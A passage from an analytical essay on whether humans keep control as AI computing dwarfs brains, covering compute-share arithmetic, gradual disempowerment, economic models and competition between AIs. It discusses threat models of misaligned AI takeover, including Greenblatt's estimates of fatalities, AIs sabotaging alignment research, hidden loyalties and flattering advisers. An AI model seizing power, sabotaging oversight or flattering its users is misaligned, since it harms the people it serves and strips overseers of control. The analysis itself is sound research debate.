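On most of these estimates, biological brains still do nearly all the computing, and Kurzweil's crossover will come a few years late by his own figures. The ten-thousandfold difference between estimates of 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain's computing power moves the date by only about eight years.

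The table does not show when machines will think as well as people. Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create, and that memory and the speed of moving data matter as much as arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures come from the chips' specifications, and it warns in *AI Chip Sales* that real performance can differ. The figures also leave out phones, ordinary computers and some smaller makers of AI chips.

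### From parity to one millionth

Suppose machines reach parity and their capacity then doubles every year. After *n* years they do 2ⁿ units of computing for every unit that brains do, so the biological share is

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ).

The share falls from a half to a third in the first year and to about 3% after five years. It is about 0.1% after ten years and roughly one millionth after twenty.

Doubling computing capacity every year for twenty years would require an extraordinary rise in spending. Epoch AI estimates that the world spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, almost 1% of world output, and that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate of improvement, spending would have to rise by about 54% a year to double capacity annually. After twenty years it would be some 5,500 times higher, or around fifty times today's world output. Epoch expects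 that even over the next few years, the present pace can continue only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Slower growth would only delay this result. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving by 30% a year, capacity would double about every 2.6 years. The biological share would then fall to 0.1% about 26 years after parity and to one millionth after about 53 years, which is within a human lifetime.

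### Thorstad's case against fast growth

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil sets out a theory of why growth should speed up. He assumes that the computing power a given sum of money buys (*V*) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (*W*), so V = c₁W, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, producing "double exponential" growth.

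The argument assumes that a unit of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, which is doubtful. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, but only because of huge increases in money and staff, as the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. In drug research, a billion dollars bought more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. AIs doing research might be better than people at keeping track of existing knowledge, but Thorstad thinks they would run out of easy discoveries too.

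He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process become instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Chips face physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. More computing power may also improve results surprisingly little. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power gave only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

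Thorstad warns that fast growth often levels off. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the human population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that passed three weeks ago.

This is a good case against the idea Thorstad is criticising, that self-improving AI will quickly become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The displacement version requires much less. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. If they do, and their owners can copy them, the biological share can collapse without any machine becoming much cleverer than a person. He notes that a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. But a thousandfold increase after parity is enough to cut the biological share to 0.1%.

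The evidence on diminishing returns weakens the step from more computing to more thinking. If a million times more computing produces far less than a million times more useful thought, then humans' share of the useful thought is larger than their share of the computing, though how much larger is hard to say. Weather forecasts are better evidence for Thorstad than chess ratings, which use a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a linear gain in rating means an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Copying an AI also differs from giving one AI more computing power, because each copy is another worker. But AI workers would presumably get in each other's way or wait for the same experiment to finish, as human workers do.

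Bottlenecks could help humans more directly. If a tenth of every important job had to stay with people, they would remain indispensable even with a millionth of the world's computing power. This would last only until machines could do that tenth too, and neither Thorstad's argument nor Kurzweil's shows that some of the work will always need a human.

Growth could also stop before parity. Epoch's figures imply that buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If annual purchases rose to two and a half times that number and stayed there, and each chip lasted five years, the stock would level off near 170 million. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that is about 2% of the human total, and the argument would fail at its third step. At 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, it is twice the human total. An objection based on slowing growth therefore requires both that growth stop early and that brains compute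 more than the lowest estimates suggest.

The release version is more vulnerable to Thorstad's evidence, which concerns claims like Kurzweil's promise of a millionfold gain in intelligence for every person by 2045.

### Where the physical limits lie

Computing takes energy, so it cannot grow exponentially forever. The argument depends on whether growth would reach physical limits early enough to preserve biological humans' share.

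All human brains run on about 166 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, which is close to the peak demand of New York State. So AI could already draw almost a fifth as much power as all human brains. If we count the rest of the body as overhead for the brain, each person uses about 100 watts, and the figure falls to about 4%.

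Energy is an obstacle in the short run. Including overheads, today's chips need about 1,500 watts per H100-equivalent, or 75 times what a brain uses. Matching all human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would therefore take about 12 terawatts, more than half of humanity's current energy use. Parity in 2031 would require much more efficient chips, an enormous construction programme, or both.

The ultimate limits are much further off. Kurzweil notes that sunlight supplies the Earth with more than 10,000 times the energy people need. That is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, a million times the power all human brains use. If machines used 1% of it with today's chips, they would have about 140 times the computing power of humanity, and the biological share of the total would be 0.7%. If they became as efficient as brains, that share would be 0.01%. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much power as human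 brains use, though machines would have to leave the Earth to collect most of it.

Machines could also become more efficient than brains. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts would allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Carlsmith used this limit to put an upper bound on how much the brain could be computing. If the brain needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a machine could in principle do far more with the same power.

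Kurzweil's boldest forecast seems to conflict with these limits. *The Six Epochs* predicts that by 2100 nonbiological intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than unaided human intelligence. If that means all human brains together, even at one erasure per operation, ordinary computers at room temperature would need about sixty times the Sun's output. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* replies that very cold computers would need less energy, as would "reversible" ones, which avoid erasing information. Perhaps they would, but nobody has built reversible computers on anything like that scale.

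The displacement version doesn't depend on such numbers. Suppose machines were as efficient as brains, started with the same capacity as all human brains combined, and doubled that capacity every year. In the twentieth year they would use up all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and growth on this planet would have to stop. By then the biological share of computing would be about one millionth. So the objection from physical limits is right that growth would stop, but those limits would do almost nothing to protect the biological share.

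These calculations do raise a different problem for the argument. Collecting 1% of the Earth's sunlight with ordinary solar panels would require covering roughly a tenth of the planet's surface. Somebody would have to decide to do that, and many people would hate it. A singleton aligned with their ideal values could limit the growth of computing if they wanted it to. In a world with many AIs, people would need an agreement that held against everyone who stood to gain from breaking it. So the premise that computing will keep growing depends partly on what the most powerful systems are trying to do, not only on technology.

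### What the computing is for

If computing growth continues, biological humans will eventually do a tiny fraction of the world's thinking. The argument then depends on its fourth step, that whoever does the thinking steers the world.

That step is false if it is a claim about quantity. By common estimates, there are around 20 quadrillion ants with about 250,000 neurons each. Ants therefore have several times as many neurons as humans do, but they don't run the world. Unlike ants, advanced AIs could plan and coordinate as people can. But then ability matters as well as quantity, and so does the purpose that ability serves.

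The AI chips now in use are a closer comparison. According to Epoch AI, Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Outside estimates suggest that in the middle of that year, about half of Meta's AI computing went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. These systems make far more choices in a day than all of Meta's staff, and they influence billions of people in the service of Meta's advertising business. Doubling the number of chips would not give the systems any more control over the goals of that business.

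Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. A mathematician who asks an AI to prove a conjecture hands over a lot of thinking but still chooses the conjecture.

Even if machines did 99.9999% of the world's thinking, human values could still steer the world through them. The falling biological share measures who does the thinking or, in Carlsmith's security guard example, who does the guarding. Alignment is supposed to settle whose values direct the guard, so the share calculation can't show that alignment makes no difference.

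A defender of the argument can offer a better version of the fourth step. Directing someone's work requires some ability to follow it, which would be hard for people doing only a millionth of the thinking. Even if they spent all their thought on checking the machines, they would have one second for every eleven and a half days of comparable machine thinking. They would have to rely on AIs to check other AIs and leave nearly every detail to the machines. For example, if someone told an AI to run a city well, the AI might have to make a billion decisions to carry out that one instruction. Most of what matters about the city would depend on how the AI decided what the instruction left open.

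This is a serious problem, but it makes alignment more important and raises the standard alignment has to meet. While people do much of the thinking, they can notice an AI's mistakes and correct them. Once they do a millionth of it, a flaw in the AI's idea of what they want may never be corrected. Task alignment also becomes less adequate, because instructions cover a smaller share of what the machines do and the machines need a better understanding of what people care about.

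Humans could also lose out in other ways, even if machines are well aligned. People may fail to keep their property once nobody needs their work, and AIs that serve only themselves may outcompete AIs that serve humans. Neither outcome follows just from humans having a small share of computing. A country's richest pensioners may do very little of its thinking and still have a large say in what it produces, as long as its laws protect them and its workers respect those laws.

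Some people would count it as a harm to lose the thinking itself to machines. Even if an AI that pursued ideal values left them some discoveries and decisions to make, they would know that the machines could have done the work in a moment.

### Who would offer the merger?

The release version seems to avoid all this, because people who have merged with the machines don't need to worry about what the machines will do to them. Kurzweil tells people who fear having to compete with AI that it "is not an alien invasion" and "will reflect our humanity". He places AI in a line of tools that began when an early ancestor picked up a stick to reach a higher branch.

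Unlike a stick, however, an advanced AI may have aims of its own. Saying that AI will reflect our humanity therefore amounts to predicting that alignment will succeed, at least roughly. Without that prediction, it is unclear why the merger would happen at all. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), as quoted by Publishers Weekly, Kurzweil predicts that people will engineer the necessary brain–computer interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". Thorstad likewise says uploading might follow an intelligence explosion "if all goes well". According to the same literature, AI would be able to make humanity extinct or irrelevant if all goes badly.

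Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, but the first connections to the brain only in the late 2030s and the full merger in 2045. Suppose that machine capacity also matched biological capacity in 2029 and then doubled every year, an assumption generous to his schedule. The biological share of the total would be about 0.2% in 2038 and 0.0015% in 2045. For a decade or more, unmerged humans would live beside machines that did nearly all the thinking, and would depend on those machines, or on whoever controlled them, to build and share the technology for merging.

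A misaligned AI would have little reason to put robots into eight billion people's brains, while a task-aligned AI would do it for customers who asked and could pay. In Kurzweil's design, most of a customer's new mind would run on computers in the cloud, and the owner of those computers could raise the price or read, change or switch off the customer's thoughts. Only an AI or a government that cared about what people would want on reflection could be expected to protect customers from such an owner and to offer the merger to people who could not pay.

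The share calculation also applies inside a merged person's head. If digital neurons expand someone's intelligence a millionfold, the original brain does about a millionth of that person's thinking. If whoever does the thinking always steers, then the digital part is in charge, and the biological human has been left behind in their own skull. Kurzweil would presumably answer that the digital part belongs to the person and serves what they care about. That may be right, but it gives up the fourth step of the argument, and an unmerged human with a well-aligned AI could give the same answer. (Whether the merged person is still the same person is a further question.)

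Merging with machines might not keep people competitive either. *The Six Epochs* describes human thinking as "extremely slow", because the basic operations of neurons take several million times longer than those of electronic circuits. If a merged person's brain has to approve each decision, the person can act only as fast as neurons allow, and purely digital rivals will be faster. If the brain doesn't have to approve anything, the person can keep up, but the biological part no longer controls what they do.

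Some people would refuse to merge, for religious reasons or because they like being human. Kurzweil mentions "unenhanced biological humanity" only to say that the changes will seem to it to tear history apart. The displacement version of the argument applies fully to people who refuse. If they lose their jobs and their say in politics by refusing, their neighbours' choice to merge was not entirely free. And if the merged think a million times more than the unmerged, the unmerged will depend on the goodwill of former humans as well as AIs.

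## Whether humans can keep influence and resources without being needed

Employers pay most people today because the work needs doing, not out of goodwill, and governments look after people partly because they pay taxes and could make trouble. If AI did all useful work better and more cheaply than people can, it is unclear what would keep people provided for, and whether anything would keep them in charge.

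The best-known pessimistic answer comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without them. As AI replaces people, that reason disappears, and humans can gradually lose their influence without any AI seizing power. The century-long example follows this pattern.

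### How institutions came to serve people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to workers. People therefore supply most of the work and most of the demand. Someone can buy a coffee even if nobody who supplies it cares about them, because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money. The buyer has money mainly because they do useful work too. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and companies start to serve whoever has money instead.

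Companies have reasons to replace human workers with AI beyond its speed and the low cost of copying it. Employers must follow wage and safety rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. And once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes it disappear sooner.

Culture has also depended on people, though less obviously, because ideas and practices needed human followers to survive. A recipe or a method of settling disputes spreads because it helps those who adopt it. Harmful ideologies spread too, but one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume most of the world's culture, an ideology could thrive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations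 with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in training data. Later models from other companies would adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, so they need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Norway is one exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and still is. But it still taxes its citizens and needs them to work, so it doesn't show what happens when a state can do without them entirely.

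A possible remedy is to use one of these systems to correct another. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes citizens dependent on the state just when the state stops depending on them. If the state also protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would limit that power, but it would also leave the state more exposed to AI-made culture that shapes voters' beliefs. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising for further automation.

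In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson asks why the economy, culture and the state, which all start out in reasonable shape, wouldn't keep each other that way. The answer depends on whether people lose their economic power when they lose their wages.

Whether people would value such a future also depends on how much they lose. Kulveit and colleagues describe *relative disempowerment*, in which people grow richer while their share of the world's decisions shrinks towards zero. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate art for wider audiences than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't reliably get food or shelter, because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they need.

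### What the argument assumes about alignment

Society as a whole can drift away from what people want even if no AI deceives anyone and each system does what it was told, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions is not enough. The argument depends on the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes to gradual scenarios in general.

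In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit clarified that by an aligned AI he meant one that "does what the developer wants and approves" and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He accepts that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" instead means carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. So the argument concerns task alignment, and is compatible with the claim that a powerful AI with ideal values would prevent the problem.

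Davidson thinks that every convincing version of the story either involves misaligned AI or ends with a few people holding all the power. He also doubts that AI would stay only slightly misaligned for long. He argues that developers could set millions of AIs to work on alignment, each thinking over a hundred times faster than a person, and that AIs that weren't sabotaging the work would probably make progress. This seems plausible for technical faults. But if the problem is that a company's AI serves the company, better alignment research will make it serve the company more faithfully.

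### Living on capital

Davidson's main reply is that people who earn no wages can still own things. If the law doesn't let AIs own property, all income goes to humans. If AIs do earn wages, competition between copies may push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, which would leave them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because they could have superhuman AI invest for them. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a related argument that everyone would have equally good AI advisers and earn the same return, so the distribution of wealth would stay roughly as it was when AI took over the work.

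Millidge disagrees in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within one or two centuries they had a minor role at best. Their wealth was in farmland, while the highest returns came from factories and railways. They couldn't have just bought a share of every business, because much of the growth came from new firms that needed little outside money. Shareholders also know far less about a company than its managers do, and they would know even less about one run by AIs.

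He adds a piece of arithmetic. If 1% of the economy leaks to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents usually capture less than half of the new value, and at exactly half, their share falls below 1% after seven rounds. (This treats the old capital as negligible beside the new, which is true only when growth is very fast.)

The aristocrats, however, lost their wealth to other humans. For humanity as a whole to lose its wealth this way, AIs must be able to keep the wealth that humans lose. Millidge sees little direct commercial reason to build AIs that act on their own behalf, and wants to prevent people from creating them. But in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one co-author said the assumption about AI rights would start to break down first.

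People might also keep their property on paper but lose control of it. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king had a large say in what such officials collected and could spend the proceeds. Today they collect in his name, but he has almost no say. A commenter objected that this change was hardly peaceful. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way after seeing what happened to those who resisted. On that reading, the monarchy's loss of power resembles a violent AI takeover more than a gradual one.

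The ownership reply has a deeper weakness, because property is worth only as much as others are willing to enforce. David Duvenaud, another co-author of the paper, points out that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. In a world without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, so property rights would have to hold indefinitely. With a 1% chance of losing their property each year, people would have only a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. With a 0.1% chance, they would probably keep it for a century, but would have only a 37% chance of keeping it for a thousand years. The agents who had to respect these rights would also be far better than the owners at law, persuasion and war.

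Aligned AI would help owners a great deal, since AI lawyers and guards could defend them as skilfully as anyone attacked them. But this would not be enough if the courts and the army turned against them. The AIs that run those institutions would have to stay loyal to a legal order that protects people who contribute nothing to it. Davidson suggests making that order easier to sustain by giving everyone money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. People would then not need the government to vote them an income every year, though they would still depend on it not to take the investment.

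### What economic models predict

Several economists have modelled what people would earn in such a world. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do every kind of work for some finite amount of computing, and that the world's supply of computing grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and computers are paid for what they add to output. If all work is essential to growth, output ends up as

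A × (Q + H),

where Q is the world's supply of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace all human workers, and A is how much a unit of computing produces.

Wages don't fall to zero in this model. Computing that replaces a worker can't be used for something else, so the worker can earn as much as that computing is worth. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before. Humans may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in the arts or hospitality, because it isn't worth automating, though the cost of automating it still caps their wages. But labour's share of income falls along with the biological share of the world's thinking. It is at most H / (Q + H), where Q is the amount of computing and H is the amount needed to replace everyone, so it tends to zero as computing grows. Once Q is 999 times H, workers receive at most 0.1% of all income.

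*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, human wages rise while AI complements human work, then stagnate or collapse as AI replaces it, and economic power ends up with the owners of AI. The results differ largely because Restrepo assumes computing power stays scarce enough for a person's work to be worth something, while this model considers AI that replaces labour completely.

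Even Restrepo's result doesn't guarantee that people could afford to live. His model doesn't treat land separately, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI industries to compete for it. If data centres can outbid farmers for fields, food might become so expensive that people struggle to buy it even with higher wages.

With labour earning so little, most people's incomes would depend on what they owned. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel consider this in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, assuming full automation and secure property. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell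 and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95, when the highest in any country so far is 0.63. In practice the rich save more and can buy into private companies that others can't, so the gap would keep widening. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines that make their cheap labour more productive. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only remedy, unless the rich became far more generous.

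The rich might not have to be very generous to prevent poverty. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a scenario in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to foreigners. Their wealth would have to double about 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1% could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take only a few years if the economy doubled every few months. So humans could stay rich on average, and even the poorest could live well, while nearly everyone lost their bargaining power.

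These models all assume, without testing, that property would be secure. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, that economic debates about AI often leave such key assumptions unstated.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect competition between companies to lead to some form of AI takeover once AI can do all valuable work. In their best scenario, the AI in charge is aligned with the long-run flourishing of humanity, and growth rises towards 20–30% a year. This scenario is good by assumption, much like the first row of Soares's table. In the other scenarios, humans go extinct, either immediately or later. A planner who cared about human welfare and had a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to lower the chance of extinction, and might prefer not to build the AI at all if some risk remained. The paper also notes briefly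 that a lasting balance of power between several AIs would be bad for human influence and access to resources.

### Why leaders might fail to stop it

Davidson finds it hard to see how the most powerful people could lose out if alignment succeeded. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. They would want truthful superintelligent advisers and could have them, and these advisers would warn them if they were losing out. Because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly, they should be able to strike a deal. At worst, they could retreat to a bunker while their AIs competed, then come out and claim what the AIs had won. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among humans.

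Kulveit replied that a few dozen people don't really control states and large corporations. A president or chief executive is often closer to a servant of the institution, and the institution's AIs would serve it too. If a government's AIs are loyal to the state, officials may end up approving decisions they have no real power to change. If the AIs are loyal to the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which citizens and the state itself would resist. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people.

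Another of the paper's authors thinks leaders might understand the danger and accept it. Someone could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI do as it pleased with their domain afterwards. Each person who took such a deal would put pressure on the rest, because those who refused might lose power before their patience could matter. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

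Davidson objected that this story seems to involve misalignment again, since a leader could hand over to an AI that would keep serving their interests. The co-author answered that safe AI may perform worse than unsafe AI, so competition could stop people from using a solution to alignment even after it was found. This is probably the strongest answer in the exchange, but it concedes part of Davidson's point, because the AIs people ended up using would not be aligned.

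Good advice may also go unheeded. One participant in the discussion asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers now. When Davidson argued against his own view as strongly as he could, he imagined customers who prefer AI that flatters them and companies that stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths. He also saw that honest advisers might not be enough for countries to trust a treaty. One country's AI would first have to inspect the other country's AI for hidden loyalties, but the other country won't allow an inspection by an AI it hasn't inspected.

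AI Impacts raises the same puzzle about the present. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk but keep building it. It isn't obvious which step towards a joint pause is impossible for people with their money and connections. Their failure to agree on a pause suggests that knowing about a danger is not enough to make people agree to stop, although none of them has a superintelligent adviser the others would trust.

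Who is right may make little difference to most people. Even if Davidson is right, a few dozen humans would keep control and everyone else would lose it, and most people alive now would reject that future.

### The price of sparing the Earth

Even if humans lost control, AIs might give up very little by leaving them alone. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation could leave the Earth its sunlight and still capture nearly all of the Sun's output. The same share of $100 billion would be about $45.

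Yudkowsky uses a similar comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, since billionaires don't give that money to any stranger who wants it. A commenter raised Yudkowsky's comparison against Vladimir Nesov's essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, and Nesov replied that billionaires can't afford to help everyone in need. Giving $45 to every person alive would cost more than $350 billion. But there is only one humanity to save, and it would be hard for an AI to overlook.

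The share is this small only once machines have spread across the solar system. Expansion begins on Earth, where people occupy the land, need the water and would die if industry overheated the oceans. An industry that used all the sunlight reaching the Earth would have to double 31 times before it used all the Sun's light. AIs would therefore have to decide whether to accommodate people while most of the AIs' resources were still on Earth.

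*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, considers misaligned AIs that have seized power. Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Nesov estimates that about four billion galaxies are reachable and that one slips out of reach every few years as the universe expands. If one is lost every three years, a year's delay would lose the AIs about one part in twelve billion of the reachable galaxies. So an AI that is willing to wait would still lose very little by keeping humans alive early on.

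Delaying to spare humans would be a significant sacrifice for AIs in a race. If their industries double every month, an AI that loses a month ends up with an industry half the size of its rival's. Greenblatt lists such a race among the cases where slight concern for humans would not save them, along with AIs that are impatient and AIs that never act on such a small priority. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least slight concern for human survival. He guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill around half of all people on average.

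A commenter thought this too hopeful, because one part in a billion of the reachable universe can still be several whole galaxies. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that cared slightly about humans and much more about something else might spend nothing on humans. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, and that people often show such restraint. Few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, even if they could do a lot of good with it. Whether AIs would show the same restraint depends on their values, however small the sacrifice.

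People also may not want to be kept alive in the way that uses the fewest resources. Greenblatt notes that an AI could destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as uploads for perhaps a trillionth of its resources. Preserving the Earth as well would take more, though probably still less than a billionth.

### A comfortable sliver

Nesov thinks that if current AI development soon leads to AIs that can advance technology without human help, humanity will probably survive and may live very well, but on a tiny share of the resources within reach. He expects AIs to own and run the rest permanently. He puts the chance of extinction at roughly 20%, and the chance that humanity gets a significant share of the reachable universe at about 2%.

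Nesov's argument assumes only that AIs care about people a little, about as much as humans might care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want to see it destroyed if they could easily and safely leave it alone. Nesov thinks that training on human writing, or even half-successful alignment, might produce this much concern. He also argues that not being needed would protect humans from exploitation. Farmers treat factory-farmed animals badly because they get something out of them, whereas advanced AIs would get nothing out of exploiting humans. A superintelligence that decided to keep humans around could make their small share an excellent place to live.

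One commenter called this balance fragile, because humans would die out if the AIs cared slightly less about them, and the AIs would share real power if they cared slightly more. Nesov agrees that the argument fails without some minimal alignment. He also assumes that the AIs can keep their own values from drifting, so their concern for humans never fades.

The loss would become clearer over time. People couldn't expand their minds to match the strongest AIs, because their share wouldn't contain enough matter and energy. After the stars burned out, that share would run down, and people would have to live shorter lives or in smaller numbers. Nesov therefore thinks humanity should wait, for a thousand years if necessary, before creating rivals for the universe. At one galaxy every three years, humanity would lose about 330 galaxies out of four billion by waiting that long.

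Many people alive now might accept the future Nesov predicts if they had an accurate picture of it. Few of them expected to own a galaxy, and a safe home, good health and a very long life would be more than most people have had. They might also keep control of their own affairs, since Nesov thinks a superintelligence could let weaker minds make their own decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues compare people in a similar position to farm cattle, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. People who object to being kept, however kindly, would reject this future. Others might object that they could do nothing if the AIs changed their minds.

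People who reflected for longer could come to opposite conclusions. Someone who mainly wanted their family and community to flourish would lose little, but a person who concluded that the universe should hold as many good lives as possible would lose nearly everything unless the AIs had the same goal.

If a future can be good whether or not anyone endorses it, what the AIs do with the other galaxies matters far more than human comfort. In a discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one commenter argues that if AIs deserve to inherit the future as much as human children do, a peaceful and gradual loss of human power is much less troubling. But the AIs might fill those galaxies with machinery that feels nothing and serves no purpose anyone would recognise as worthwhile, which would leave human comfort as almost the only good thing in the reachable universe.

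## Whether good values survive competition

What fills those galaxies depends on whose values direct the AIs that reach them. Suppose developers solve technical alignment, and every AI faithfully serves some person's or group's values. The AIs would still compete for energy, matter and territory, and some values might do better than others.

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith examined how competition can erode good values. Power helps competitors win, so those who give up some goodness for more power gain an advantage. An employer in a highly competitive industry gives staff only as much holiday as keeps them productive. If competition is harsh enough, competitors might likewise keep consciousness only where it is useful, and replace conscious workers with cheaper ones that feel nothing.

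Researchers call the competitive disadvantage that comes from making an AI safe or well directed an *alignment tax*. Part of it is technical. For example, it is easier to train an AI to maximise clicks than wellbeing, because clicks are easier to measure. Better engineering might remove that part, but a value can also be a disadvantage because of what it requires. An AI that refuses to lie is at a disadvantage wherever a lie would work, however well its developers trained it. Carlsmith thinks disadvantages of this second kind best explain why gradual disempowerment still frightens people who assume that alignment is solved.

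### Races that nobody wants to run

Competition can leave everyone worse off even when nobody's values are bad. Suppose two civilisations are dividing 100 galaxies, and both want galaxies to live in. If both expand at an economical pace, they get 50 each. Either could expand faster by using 40% of the galaxies it captures as fuel. If only one does, it captures all 100 and has 60 left, while the other gets nothing. If both do, they capture 50 each and have 30 left. Each is better off racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 30 galaxies instead of 50.

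The economist Robin Hanson described a wasteful race to colonise space in "Burning the Cosmic Commons". In an arms race, two countries that fear each other may similarly both build arsenals when both would rather spend the money on something else. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" collects many such traps.

Everyone caught in a trap like this would prefer an agreement to escape it. Such agreements are hard to make and enforce, but better technology may help, because AIs might be able to inspect each other's code or bind themselves to their promises. Carlsmith is therefore optimistic about avoiding many of these races, and he criticizes Alexander's essay for not separating them clearly enough from conflicts that no agreement can remove.

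The situation is different if one of the two civilisations is a power-maximiser, which counts every galaxy it captures as a success, whether or not the galaxy is burnt. By its own standards it scores 50 if neither side races, 100 if it races alone, and 50 if both race, so it gains nothing from an agreement to slow down together. The other civilisation still loses 20 galaxies when both race, so the whole loss falls on it. Carlsmith compares trying to cooperate with such an agent to trying to cooperate with a leopard.

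The power-maximiser might still accept a border, keeping half the galaxies and leaving the rest alone, if fighting would slow its growth. But it would use up its own half, and the border would have to hold for as long as anything remained in the other.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out the claim that, over the long-run future, whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from a mathematical argument about games such as noughts and crosses. The second player can't have a method that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, and an extra mark on the board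 never hurts the player who has it. If Christiano's claim is right, people who start with 99% of the world's resources, and have AI as capable as anyone else's, should end up with roughly 99% of the influence.

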